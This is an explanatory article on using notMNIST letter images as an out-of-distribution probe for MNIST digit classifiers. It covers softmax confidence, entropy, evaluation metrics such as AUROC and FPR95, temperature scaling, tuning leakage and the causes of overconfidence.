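# Testing MNIST digit classifiers on letters: notMNIST as an out-of-distribution probe

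## Why show letters to a classifier that knows only digits?

The notMNIST test checks how an image classifier behaves on a kind of image it never learned to recognise. A researcher trains a neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, until it classifies new digits almost without error. The researcher then shows the network pictures of letters, usually from a set called notMNIST, and records how much probability it assigns to its answers. Every answer is wrong because the network can only output digits, so a good network should assign far less probability to its answers on letters than on digits. The letters are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs because they come from a different source than the training data, while new MNIST digits are in-distribution.

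The digits in MNIST come from American census workers and high school students, who filled in sample forms for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology around 1990. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels in greyscale, with the digit shrunk to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred. The set has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. It leaves little room to measure further gains in accuracy, because a single convolutional network, the usual type for images, can misread as few as 0.25% of the test digits. But that error rate doesn't show how the network responds to images that aren't digits, such as a picture of an A.

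### From pixels to a forced choice

An image enters the network as 784 numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through several layers, using weights that training has adjusted, and ends with ten raw scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so it is not yet a probability. The softmax function turns the ten logits into ten positive numbers that sum to one:

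$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the logit for digit $k$ and $p_k$ is its probability. The network's answer is the digit with the largest probability, and its confidence is that probability. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) defines confidence this way, and later researchers have followed its version of the letter test.

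Suppose an image produces a logit of 4 for the digit 7, a logit of 2 for the digit 1, and zero for the other eight digits. The exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and eight ones, which add up to 70.0. The network predicts 7 with a confidence of 54.6 / 70.0, or about 0.78. The digit 1 receives about 0.11 and each of the others about 0.014.

Predictive entropy is a second way to summarise the same ten numbers. It measures how widely the probability is spread:

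$$H = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when one digit has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, ln 10 or about 2.30, when every digit has a probability of 0.1. The example above has an entropy of about 0.92. Confidence depends only on the largest probability, while entropy depends on all ten, so entropy can change while confidence stays the same. If the digit 7 still had a probability of 0.78 and the digit 1 had the remaining 0.22, confidence would still be 0.78, but entropy would fall to about 0.53.

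Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 100 to every logit in the example would not change the probabilities. Strong evidence for all ten digits can therefore produce the same output as weak evidence for all ten. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, object to softmax partly because the predicted class's score has meaning only in comparison with the other classes. Softmax is also steep. Raising the top logit from 4 to 6 in the example increases confidence from 0.78 to 0.96.

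The formula has no term for "none of these". The ten probabilities sum to one whether the image shows a digit, a letter or a cat, and one of them is always the largest. A setting in which inputs from unknown classes can appear is usually called *open set*. Bendale and Boult (2015) observe in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* that most deep networks are built for a closed set of known labels. *Open Set Wireless Standard Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a paper on identifying radio signals, states that making the probabilities sum to one is reasonable only if the classes cover every possibility. The ten digit classes cover every image in MNIST's own test set, but they don't cover letters.

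Bendale and Boult accept that a developer can train an eleventh class, "other", on examples of known kinds of unwanted input, but point out that nobody can train it on every possible unknown object. Without an extra class, an ordinary softmax classifier can signal a problem only by spreading its probability across the digits. This signal is ambiguous, because a smudged digit that could be a 3, a 5 or an 8 also produces a spread-out answer, even though one of the ten labels is correct for it.

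### Failure without a warning

Much of the interest in this signal comes from AI safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe five research problems about accidents in machine learning systems, one of which concerns systems that meet conditions unlike their training. They argue that a model trained on one data distribution, $p_0$, and used on another, $p^*$, should often perform well on $p^*$, and should recognise when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person for help. No digit is a correct reading of an A, so the first requirement does not apply to letters, and the letter test isolates the second fairly cleanly.

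Their case for the second demand starts with a shortage of labelled examples. Developers usually have plenty during training but few or none after release, so they cannot simply count a system's mistakes as it makes them. They do have the system's own confidence, which in many designs determines whether a person looks at a case. If confidence stays high when the system gets unfamiliar input wrong, nobody has a reason to check the mistake. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a medical classifier that makes a wrong diagnosis with such high confidence that no one flags the data for inspection. The danger grows where one trained model serves as the safety check on another, such as a vision system that must confirm that a route is clear. Several of the researchers had also seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones while often remaining highly confident.

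Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) took up the argument a few months later in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They wrote that classifiers "often fail silently" when the test data differ from the training data, repeated the medical example, and then measured classifiers' confidence on unfamiliar inputs, including notMNIST.

The remedy in both papers is abstention, in which a system declines to classify an input and passes it to a person or another system. The simplest rule is a threshold. A clinic might accept every answer with a confidence of 0.9 or more and send the rest to a doctor. A wrong answer at 0.78 then takes up a few minutes of the doctor's time, but a wrong answer at 0.99 reaches the patient. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give an everyday example in which users of a food classifier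 eventually upload selfies, which the classifier should reject instead of naming a dish. They also mention self-driving cars that hand control back to the driver in strange scenes. As Amodei and colleagues concede, there may be no time to ask anyone in an emergency, so besides detecting the problem, the system needs something safe to do in the meantime.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a recent analysis of catastrophic risk, notes that a difference in distribution does not by itself establish failure. Whether a system fails depends on which features changed and how well it copes with them. The paper also points out that the relation between inputs and correct answers can shift while the inputs look the same, so a system can fail on material that seems familiar. A test with strange-looking pictures cannot detect that kind of failure.

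### New appearance and new classes

It is easy to make an MNIST classifier fail silently, even without letters. Sensoy and colleagues rotated a handwritten 1 step by step through 180 degrees and gave each version to LeNet, an early convolutional network. At small angles, LeNet classified the image correctly with high probability. It classified the image as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, still with quite high softmax probability.

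The rotated digit is an example of covariate shift. The inputs look different, but the set of correct labels stays the same, and a 1 on its side is still a 1. In symbols, the distribution of inputs $P(X)$ changes, while the rule that connects inputs to labels, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In semantic shift, the true class of an input is not among the classifier's labels, as when a digit classifier is shown an A.

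Papers define semantic shift somewhat differently. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as any change in the distribution of labels, $P(Y)$. Taken literally, that would include a batch of mail with unusually many 1s in its postcodes, even though every digit belongs to a known class. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it more narrowly as the appearance of classes that were absent from training, which fits the letter test better.

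The distinction matters because the two shifts call for opposite behaviour. The network should classify a 7 in a printed typeface as a 7, and may do so with high confidence, but it should make no prediction for a letter. Yang and colleagues similarly note that researchers mostly use covariate shift to study whether a model still classifies inputs correctly, and semantic shift to study whether it detects inputs that belong to none of its classes. A network that lost confidence on any unusual-looking input would do well on letters, but it would also reject many digits that it could have classified correctly.

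Some statistical remedies for changed data work only for covariate shift, where $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. One gives each training example $x$ the weight $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$, so that examples typical of the new conditions count for more. Amodei and colleagues warn that the assumption of an unchanged $P(Y \mid X)$ is very strong and impossible to test, which is itself a source of silent failures. Reweighting the digits can't help with letters anyway, because none of the digits has a label that would be correct for an A.

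In real data, shifts in appearance and class often occur together. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent. Printed digits differ from MNIST mainly in appearance. Handwritten letters, such as those that Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) converted to the MNIST format in *EMNIST*, differ mainly in class. notMNIST differs in both because it contains printed letters, so either change could be responsible when a network's confidence drops on it.

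### Where notMNIST came from

Yaroslav Bulatov released notMNIST in 2011. Bulatov extracted the glyphs (the drawn shapes of characters) for the capital letters A to J from publicly available fonts and stored them as small greyscale images like those of MNIST. The ten letters give notMNIST the same number of classes as MNIST. The fonts vary widely in style, so the letter A appears in many shapes, some very unlike an ordinary A.

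Bulatov cleaned about 19,000 notMNIST images by hand and left about 500,000 uncleaned. To estimate the share of wrong labels, Bulatov looked through glyphs, guessed each letter, and counted how often the guess disagreed with the character code in the font file. The estimated error rate was about 0.5% for the cleaned images and 6.5% for the uncleaned ones, or roughly 95 and 32,500 wrong labels.

Bulatov intended notMNIST as a harder recognition task than MNIST. A standard method of the time, logistic regression on top of a stacked autoencoder (a network that first learns to compress and rebuild images), reached 98% accuracy on MNIST and about 89% on notMNIST, which is more than five times as many errors. Bulatov advised people to train on the large, dirty part and test on the clean one, since real projects tend to have a lot of poorly labelled data and only a little that is reliable. A Google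 deep learning course later used the set for its exercises, and people who tried it with convolutional networks reported accuracies of around 98%. Other people afterwards began using notMNIST as a probe set, meaning data shown to a finished classifier only to see how it reacts, to test classifiers on unfamiliar input.

The notMNIST letters are printed, though descriptions of the test often call them handwritten. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) correctly described them as "typeface characters" and used them alongside Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from many alphabets. *Distributional Gaussian Processes Layers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) bases its experiments on the correct observation that none of the notMNIST fonts are handwritten, but it calls the characters digits. Mistaking the letters for handwriting matters because it affects how the results are interpreted. If the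 letters were handwritten, a drop in confidence would be good evidence that the network had reacted to an unknown character. Since they are printed, it may have reacted to the even strokes of a typeface.

Copies of the set also differ. *Out-distribution training confers robustness to deep neural networks* (2018) used a version with 18,724 images, which corresponds to Bulatov's clean part. The loader *torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.NotMNIST* in TorchUncertainty, a software library for research on uncertainty, fetches the small part unless the user asks for the large one. randall-lab distributes a version on the Hugging Face platform with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images, the same split as MNIST. *notMNIST* (2023), a copy that someone other than Bulatov archived on the repository Zenodo, comes with a note that the data have no licence. Two papers that report results "on notMNIST"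 may therefore have used different images, and small differences between their scores mean little unless both papers name the version.

### What a good result would look like

notMNIST suited the new purpose for mostly practical reasons. Its images have the same size and format as MNIST's, so they go into a digit classifier without any conversion. By comparison, Hendrycks and Gimpel had to shrink colour photographs and turn them grey before they could show them to the same network. The labels of the two sets do not overlap, which means that a researcher can count every confident answer as a mistake without inspecting the image. Even the label errors lose most of their importance. The experimenters behind the 18,724-image version ignored the letter labels altogether, and an image of a G with the label C is, after all, still not a digit. The whole experiment is also small enough for an ordinary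 computer.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues hoped that a classifier shown digits would concentrate probability on the correct class. Nobody knows the "true" probabilities for letters, but they expected predictions closer to uniform, with about 0.1 for each digit. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks* (2019) goes further and holds that an ideal model would reach the maximum entropy, 2.30, on every notMNIST letter. A model needs to meet both requirements, because a network that always gave each digit a probability of 0.1 would reach maximum entropy on letters but could not classify digits.

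Requiring maximum entropy on every letter is probably too strict. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained several networks separately, compared their answers, and found that they agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. A person who had to label that letter as a digit would also choose 1, so the networks' answer seems reasonable. A more modest aim is for letters to usually receive lower confidence than digits, so that a threshold can separate most of them. Hendrycks and Gimpel took this approach. They regarded softmax probabilities as misleading at face value, but still useful if they tend to be lower for unfamiliar images.

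Recent work still pairs MNIST with notMNIST. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) starts from the same expectation of low entropy on digits and higher entropy on letters, and studies how an attacker could make it fail. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), which includes experiments on networks trained on MNIST, describes OOD detection as a standard benchmark for predictive uncertainty. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a small, ordinary MNIST classifier and found that its average confidence on notMNIST letters was 92%, far from the ideal of a uniform prediction.

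## How is the test run and scored?

The test requires a trained digit classifier, the MNIST test digits and a set of letters. The average confidence of 92% on notMNIST is one summary of the outcome, but it doesn't show how the same network behaves on digits. Other measures compare the network's results on digits and letters, and a network can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

### From a trained network to two lists of scores

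The researcher first trains the network on MNIST's training digits alone. The training data contains no letters, not even as examples to reject, because training on letters would make notMNIST familiar. The network can be small. Hendrycks and Gimpel used three layers of 256 units and went through the training digits 30 times, and their network misclassified 1.69% of the test digits. The results should include this error rate, since a network that has barely learned the digits may have low confidence on everything.

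The researcher then keeps the network's weights fixed during the test. Some networks, such as those of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, use batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network by their average and spread. During training, it computes these values from the batch of images being processed. If it did the same during the test, a batch of letters would change how the network handles each letter in it. The researcher therefore switches the network to the values stored from the training digits.

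Next, the researcher preprocesses the test digits and the letters in the same way, runs both through the network, and records one score per image. The score is usually confidence, but it can be any number that should be higher for familiar images, such as negative entropy. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score closely related to entropy, and its results were highly correlated with those for confidence.

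The test produces a list of digit scores and a list of letter scores. The researcher can include or leave out the digits that the network misclassifies. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe their digit list in one place as the correctly classified test images and in another as all test images. Their network's error rate is 1.69%, so the two versions differ by only 169 of 10,000 digits, but the choice would matter more for a less accurate classifier.

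### Choices that change the result

Both sets must use the same pixel values for ink and background. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges give background pixels the value 0 and ink the value 255. Each digit fits in a 20 by 20 pixel box, so at least 384 of the 784 pixels in an image are empty. If a copy of notMNIST used the opposite convention, most of its background pixels would be 255, and the scores would reflect the inverted colours as well as the letters. Looking at a few images from each set is enough to catch this.

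The letters' pixel values must also be scaled in the same way as the digits', with the same constants. Researchers usually divide pixel values by 255, and many then subtract the average of the MNIST training images and divide by their standard deviation. If the digits ran from 0 to 1 and the letters from 0 to 255, the letters would usually produce much larger logits, and therefore higher confidence, because of a programming mistake.

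The size and position of the character are harder to settle. LeCun and colleagues centred each digit by its centre of mass. They note that some classifiers make fewer errors when digits are centred by their bounding box instead, and ask anyone who does this to report it. A researcher can show the network unchanged letters or shrink and centre them like the digits. Unchanged letters may differ from digits in layout as well as shape, and the network can react to either. In *OpenOOD*, a software package and set of benchmarks for comparing OOD detection methods, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complain that even papers using the same benchmark preprocess images differently, which makes fair comparison difficult.

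It also matters which part of notMNIST is used. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the "test split", but that term does not identify a specific set of images because copies of notMNIST differ. For example, the Python library stable_datasets downloads its training and test files from another person's conversion of the data. A paper should give the number of letter images as well as the version.

notMNIST may also contain duplicates, since different font files can contain the same letter shape. A tutorial called *simple image recognition using notmnist dataset* lists the search for duplicates between the training and test sets as one of its steps. People who train a letter classifier need this step because a duplicate lets the network see a test image in advance. A digit classifier never trains on letters, so duplicates do less harm in the OOD test. They still give some shapes extra weight,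 and they become a real problem if the researcher adjusts a method on one part of notMNIST and tests it on another.

Two networks with the same design and the same training digits will get somewhat different scores, because training starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Adding more letters can't remove this variation, but repeating the training shows how large it is. The first version of OpenOOD reported a single training run per method. The revised version, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), reports the average and standard deviation of three runs for all but its largest dataset. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, the standard deviation of plain confidence's AUROC was below half a percentage point. For one more elaborate method it reached 15.5 points, so a single run of that method would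 have been unreliable.

### Averages and histograms

Mean confidence is the average of the letter scores. It is easy to understand, and a high value is a clear warning, but very different sets of scores can have the same average. If every letter has a confidence of 0.55, the mean is 0.55 and a threshold of 0.9 rejects all of them. If half the letters have a confidence of 1.0 and the other half 0.1, the mean is still 0.55, but the same threshold accepts half of them. The mean for letters also needs to be compared with the mean for digits, because if both are 0.55, the averages don't distinguish the two sets.

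Lakshminarayanan and colleagues computed the predictive entropy of every image and drew one histogram for digits and another for letters. Ideally, digits cluster near 0 and letters near 2.30. A second peak near 0 in the letter histogram means the network is almost certain about a group of letters, even if the average entropy looks acceptable.

The shape of a histogram depends partly on the width of its bars. A cumulative curve avoids this by showing, for each entropy value, the share of images at or below it. If the letter curve is at 0.3 for an entropy of 0.5, 30% of the letters have an entropy of 0.5 or less. Ideally, the letter curve stays low until entropy nears 2.30, and the digit curve rises steeply near zero. As with the averages, the letter curve is of little use without the digit curve for comparison.

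### Ranking digits above letters

AUROC turns the comparison between digits and letters into a single number. It is the probability that a randomly chosen digit has a higher score than a randomly chosen letter. With $m$ digit scores $s_i$ and $n$ letter scores $t_j$, the researcher compares every digit with every letter and counts a tie as half a win:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > t_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = t_j]\right)$$

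The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose three digits have confidences of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.70, and three letters have confidences of 0.97, 0.60 and 0.40. The digit at 0.99 scores higher than all three letters, and the other two digits each score higher than two letters. The digit scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is about 78%.

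The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" and comes from another way to calculate the same number. The researcher lowers a threshold from 1 to 0 and plots the share of digits accepted against the share of letters accepted. In the example, the curve rises to 1/3 as the threshold passes the digit at 0.99, moves right by 1/3 for the letter at 0.97, rises to 1 for the other two digits, and moves right to the end for the last two letters. The area under it is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1, which is again 7/9.

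Random scores would give an AUROC of 50%, and 100% means that every digit outranks every letter. Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest calling 90% or more excellent, 80–90% good and 70–80% fair, though they describe this scale as debatable and imprecise. AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold or on the ratio of digits to letters, so it is convenient for comparing results across papers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If the three digits had confidences of 0.9999, 0.9997 and 0.9995, and the letters 0.9998, 0.9994 and 0.9993, the AUROC would still be 78%, even though anyone who took the confidences at face value would trust all six answers. This is how Hendrycks and Gimpel's network could have an AUROC of 85% on notMNIST despite its mean confidence of 92%.

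### Lowering every confidence at once

Mean confidence has the opposite weakness, because a researcher can lower it without making letters any easier to detect. The simplest way is to divide every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature, before applying softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. The largest logit remains the largest, so the network predicts the same digit. With a logit of 4 for one digit, 2 for another and zero for the other eight, confidence falls from 0.78 at a temperature of 1 to 0.41 at 2, and to just over 0.10 at 1,000.

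The table shows the effect of a temperature of 4 on the six images from the AUROC example, assuming that each image's nine lower logits are equal.

| Image | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Letter | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| Digit | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| Digit | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Letter | 0.60 | 0.18 |
| Letter | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Mean of the digits | 0.88 | 0.29 |
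| Mean of the letters | 0.66 | 0.21 |

Mean confidence on letters falls from 0.66 to 0.21, but the AUROC is still 78% because confidence on the digits also falls and the order of the six images is unchanged. A threshold of 0.9 would now reject every image, including the digits. Raising the temperature also moves entropy histograms towards the maximum, so neither lower confidence nor higher entropy on letters is enough to show that the classifier separates them better from digits.

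In real networks the nine lower logits differ, and temperature can then change the order of images. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, worked out why. For $N$ classes and a high temperature, confidence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i (z_{\max} - z_i) + \frac{1}{2T^2}\sum_i (z_{\max} - z_i)^2}$$

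where $z_{\max}$ is the largest logit. As $T$ grows, the squared term fades faster than the other one, and the ranking comes to depend on the average gap between the largest logit and the rest. At a temperature of 1, by contrast, a single close competitor can pull confidence down sharply.

Suppose a handwritten digit could be a 4 or a 9, and the classifier gives it logits of 6 and 5 for those two classes and zero for the other eight. A letter gets a logit of 4 for one class and zero for the other nine. At a temperature of 1, the letter has the higher confidence, 0.86 against 0.72. At a very high temperature, the digit ranks first because its highest logit exceeds the other nine by an average of 5.4, compared with 4 for the letter. Liang and colleagues observed a similar pattern in classifiers of colour photographs, where familiar images tended to have larger average gaps. Their detection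 method, ODIN, combines a high temperature with a small change to each image that raises its confidence. They tried temperatures up to 1,000 and found that the benefit levelled off above about 100.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that calibration, which aims to make confidence match the share of correct predictions, normally uses much lower temperatures. These temperatures change the order of images very little. When Zhang and colleagues calibrated CIFAR-10 classifiers and tested them on similar photographs of other objects, AUROC rose from 88.03% to 88.09%, a smaller change than the variation between training runs. Readers can therefore learn little about detection from a report of lower confidence on letters unless it also gives the AUROC or the confidence on digits.

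### Fixing a threshold

A working system needs a threshold for accepting or rejecting images, but AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. The false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) measures performance at a single threshold. Liang and colleagues treat familiar images as the "positive" class, so in the letter test, FPR95 is the share of letters accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of the digits, and a lower value is better.

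Papers differ on which class is positive. Yang, Wang and colleagues follow Liang and colleagues in treating the familiar images as positive, but OpenOOD v1.5 treats the unfamiliar images as positive. FPR95 then becomes the share of digits that the system rejects when its threshold is strict enough to reject 95% of the letters. Suppose a threshold of 0.90 accepts 95 of 100 digits and 40 of 100 letters, while a threshold of 0.99 accepts 70 digits and 5 letters. FPR95 is 40% under the older convention and 30% under the newer one, for the same network and images. AUROC has the same value under both conventions, so it can't show which one a paper used.

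Under the older convention, 95% acceptance still sends 500 of the 10,000 test digits to a person, roughly three times as many as Hendrycks and Gimpel's network misread. Someone who can check only 1% of the digits needs to know how many letters pass at 99% acceptance. FPR95 doesn't measure this, and two networks with equal FPR95 may differ greatly at that level.

### How common are the letters?

The usefulness of a threshold depends on how often letters appear. Suppose a system receives 9,900 digits and 100 letters, and its threshold rejects 5% of the digits and 80% of the letters. It rejects 495 digits and 80 letters, so only 14% of the 575 rejected images are letters. If the same network received 5,000 digits and 5,000 letters, with the same threshold and error rates, it would reject 250 digits and 4,000 letters, and 94% of the rejected images would be letters.

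The system can be useful even if a low percentage of the rejected images are letters. Checking 575 images to find 80 letters may be worthwhile if misreading a letter has serious consequences, and only 20 letters remain among the 9,425 accepted images. But if the checkers want at least half of the images they see to be letters, a threshold that catches 80 letters can reject at most 80 digits, or about 0.8% of them. Even a network with a high AUROC may fail to do this, because the area under the whole curve depends only slightly on performance at such strict limits.

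Detection accuracy is also misleading when letters are rare, as Hendrycks and Gimpel warn. A detector that accepts every image judges 9,900 of the 10,000 correctly, an accuracy of 99%, but detects no letters. The threshold above judges 9,405 digits and 80 letters correctly, an accuracy of only 94.85%. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, avoid the problem by testing on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. They leave it to users to adjust for the real proportions in their application and for how serious each kind of mistake is.

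The area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPR, takes the proportions of letters and digits into account. If letters are the positive class, precision is the share of rejected images that are letters, and recall is the share of letters that the system rejects. In the example with 100 letters, precision is 14% and recall is 80%. The curve plots precision against recall for every threshold. Random scores give an area roughly equal to the share of positive images, so the baseline is 50% when there are as many letters as digits and 1% when one image in a hundred is a letter. When Hendrycks and Gimpel pooled all five of their MNIST probe sets, the digits' share of the images fell to 20%, so the baseline with digits as the positive class also fell to 20%.

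AUPR also changes with the choice of positive class. A common way to estimate the area is to rank the images by confidence and average the precision at each positive one. Ranked from highest to lowest confidence, the digits in the six-image example are in places 1, 3 and 4, with precisions of 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 81%. Ranked from lowest to highest, the letters are in places 1, 2 and 5, with precisions of 1, 1 and 3/5, which average 87%. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both versions, "In" for digits and "Out" for letters, and print beside each the random level, which a reader needs to judge whether an AUPR of, say, 60% is good or poor.

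Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use a measure closer to how people would use a classifier. They mix digits with letters, keep only the images whose confidence reaches a threshold, and compute the share the network classifies correctly, counting every letter as an error. They repeat this for many thresholds to get a curve of accuracy against threshold. Accuracy should rise with the threshold. Someone who needs a certain accuracy can read the necessary threshold off the curve and send images below it to a person or a simpler model.

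This curve depends heavily on the proportions of digits and letters. At a threshold of 0 the network classifies every image, so with 5,000 digits and 5,000 letters its accuracy is at most 50%, however well it reads digits. With 9,900 digits and 100 letters, it can reach 99%. At a higher threshold that rejects 5% of the digits and 80% of the letters, if the network classifies all the accepted digits correctly, its accuracy is 4,750 / 5,750, or 83%, in the equal mixture and 9,405 / 9,425, or 99.8%, in the other. Curves from two papers are comparable only if the papers used the same proportions.

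The curve also doesn't show how many images pass the threshold. A network that accepts a single digit and classifies it correctly has 100% accuracy at that threshold, even if it rejected the other 9,999 images in a 10,000-image mixture. Temperature adds to the problem, because a network with a higher temperature accepts fewer images at 0.9 than one with a lower temperature, even if both rank the images in the same order. It is fairer to compare the networks when both accept the same number of images.

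### Keeping the test letters out of the tuning

Many detection methods have settings, such as the temperature in ODIN. Tuning them on the test letters makes the score too optimistic, because a deployed system would face inputs that nobody has collected for tuning.

Liang and colleagues used a milder form of this. For each set of unfamiliar images, they held out 1,000 images and tried 210 combinations of 10 temperatures and 21 sizes of image change. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the rest of the set. No image was used for both tuning and testing, but the settings were still fitted to the kind of image in the test. They report that the choice of tuning images appeared to make no difference. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list ODIN's procedure among the practices that leak information about the test and lead to overoptimistic results.

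Leakage matters more for methods that can adapt more freely. Shafaei and colleagues measured this with three datasets at a time: one familiar, one unfamiliar for tuning, and another unfamiliar one for the test. Their datasets included MNIST, notMNIST and several sets of photographs. Their most adaptable method was a network trained directly to separate the familiar set from the tuning set. It was almost perfect when the test images came from those two sets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the unfamiliar test images came from a third, where guessing would give 50%. Methods with fewer adjustable parts generally lost less accuracy. A plain confidence threshold has only one adjustable number, and AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold at all, so the baseline test on letters is less vulnerable to leakage than the methods that try to improve on it.

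OpenOOD v1.5 tunes detection methods on unfamiliar classes that do not appear in the test. For its CIFAR-10 benchmark, it sets aside 1,000 of the familiar test photographs and 1,000 unfamiliar photographs from 20 categories absent from the unfamiliar test images. An automatic search selects the settings with the best AUROC on these validation images and applies them to the test. The benchmark also uses validation images to choose between saved versions of a network, since choosing the version that does best on the test set is a form of tuning. Methods that train on unfamiliar images must likewise use classes that are not in the test. The first OpenOOD let these classes overlap, and Zhang and colleagues write that this had silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

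Taken literally, the rule would allow a researcher to tune on the notMNIST letters A to E and test on F to J. The classes would differ, but the fonts would be the same, so a method could adapt to the look of printed type. Shafaei and colleagues set the stricter goal that the tuning and test sets should ideally have no similarity, and they recommend making the tuning set as varied as possible. Tuning on photographs or random noise would come closer to this goal than tuning on other letters.

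Researchers can set the threshold using only digits. They can set aside 10,000 of the 60,000 training digits, as Shafaei and colleagues did, train the network on the other 50,000, and find the confidence that 95% of the held-out digits exceed. Because this threshold is fixed before the network processes any letters, the share of letters above it is a fair estimate of how many the network would accept as digits.

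## Why are ordinary networks confident about letters?

A digit classifier is often confident about letters because training on digits rewards large gaps between logits, and letters contain many of the strokes that produce those gaps. Ordinary training also includes no images that the network should be unsure about. A theorem shows that confidence can approach 100% on inputs far outside the range of the training data, but it does not by itself explain the results on letters.

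### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested their fully connected three-layer network on five probe sets, using confidence as the only detection score. In a fully connected network, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before it.

| Probe set | AUROC | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| notMNIST letters | 85% | 92% |
| Omniglot characters | 96% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs in greyscale | 95% | 87% |
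| Gaussian noise (pixel values from a bell curve) | 90% | 91% |
| Uniform noise (all pixel values equally likely) | 99% | 83% |

notMNIST had the worst result on both measures. The network was even more confident about the letters than about the digits it misread, which had a mean confidence of 86%. Anyone who took confidence as the chance of a correct answer would therefore have trusted its answers on letters more than its ordinary mistakes.

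Digits still usually ranked above letters, but only because their confidence was higher still, so a useful threshold would have to be very high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel later trained another network of the same size, with extra parts for an add-on detector. The network's confidence alone reached an AUROC of 87% on notMNIST and 88% on Gaussian noise, so the letters were barely harder to detect than the noise. This baseline is still in use; *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), for example, applies it to classifiers of scanned documents given documents outside their 16 categories.

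### Training rewards large logits

During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. For an image whose correct digit is $y$, it is

$$L = -\ln p_y$$

In the earlier example, with logits of 4, 2 and eight zeros, the top digit has a probability of 0.78. If that digit is correct, the loss is 0.25. If all the logits double, to 8, 4 and eight zeros, the probability rises to 0.98 and the loss falls to 0.02. The network can double its logits by doubling the weights and constants in its last layer. It still predicts the same digit, so its accuracy doesn't change.

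Once the network classifies every training digit correctly, larger logits always reduce the loss further, though never to zero. In practice, training stops after a fixed number of passes through the data, and many researchers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay reduces overconfidence, but it applies to the weights in general and carries no information about which images should receive low confidence.

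Doubling the last layer also doubles the logits for letters. If a letter's logits are 3, 1 and eight zeros, doubling them raises the network's confidence from 0.65 to 0.96. This higher confidence on letters doesn't affect the training loss because the training set contains no letters.

The exponential in softmax makes the effect stronger. The ratio between two digits' probabilities is $e$ raised to the gap between their logits. A gap of 2 gives a ratio of about 7 to 1, a gap of 4 gives 55 to 1, and a gap of 8 gives almost 3,000 to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute many high-confidence errors to this rapid growth. A network spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits only when their logits are nearly equal, and training on digits does nothing to make them so for a letter.

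### Letters share features with digits

The growth of logits turns a small preference for one digit into near certainty, but a letter must first produce that preference. It comes from the features in the network's last hidden layer, which are numbers that summarise the image. Each logit is a weighted sum of these features. Training favours features that distinguish one digit from another. For instance, a loop helps to separate a 0 from a 1, and a network that responds to loops will also respond to the loop in a D.

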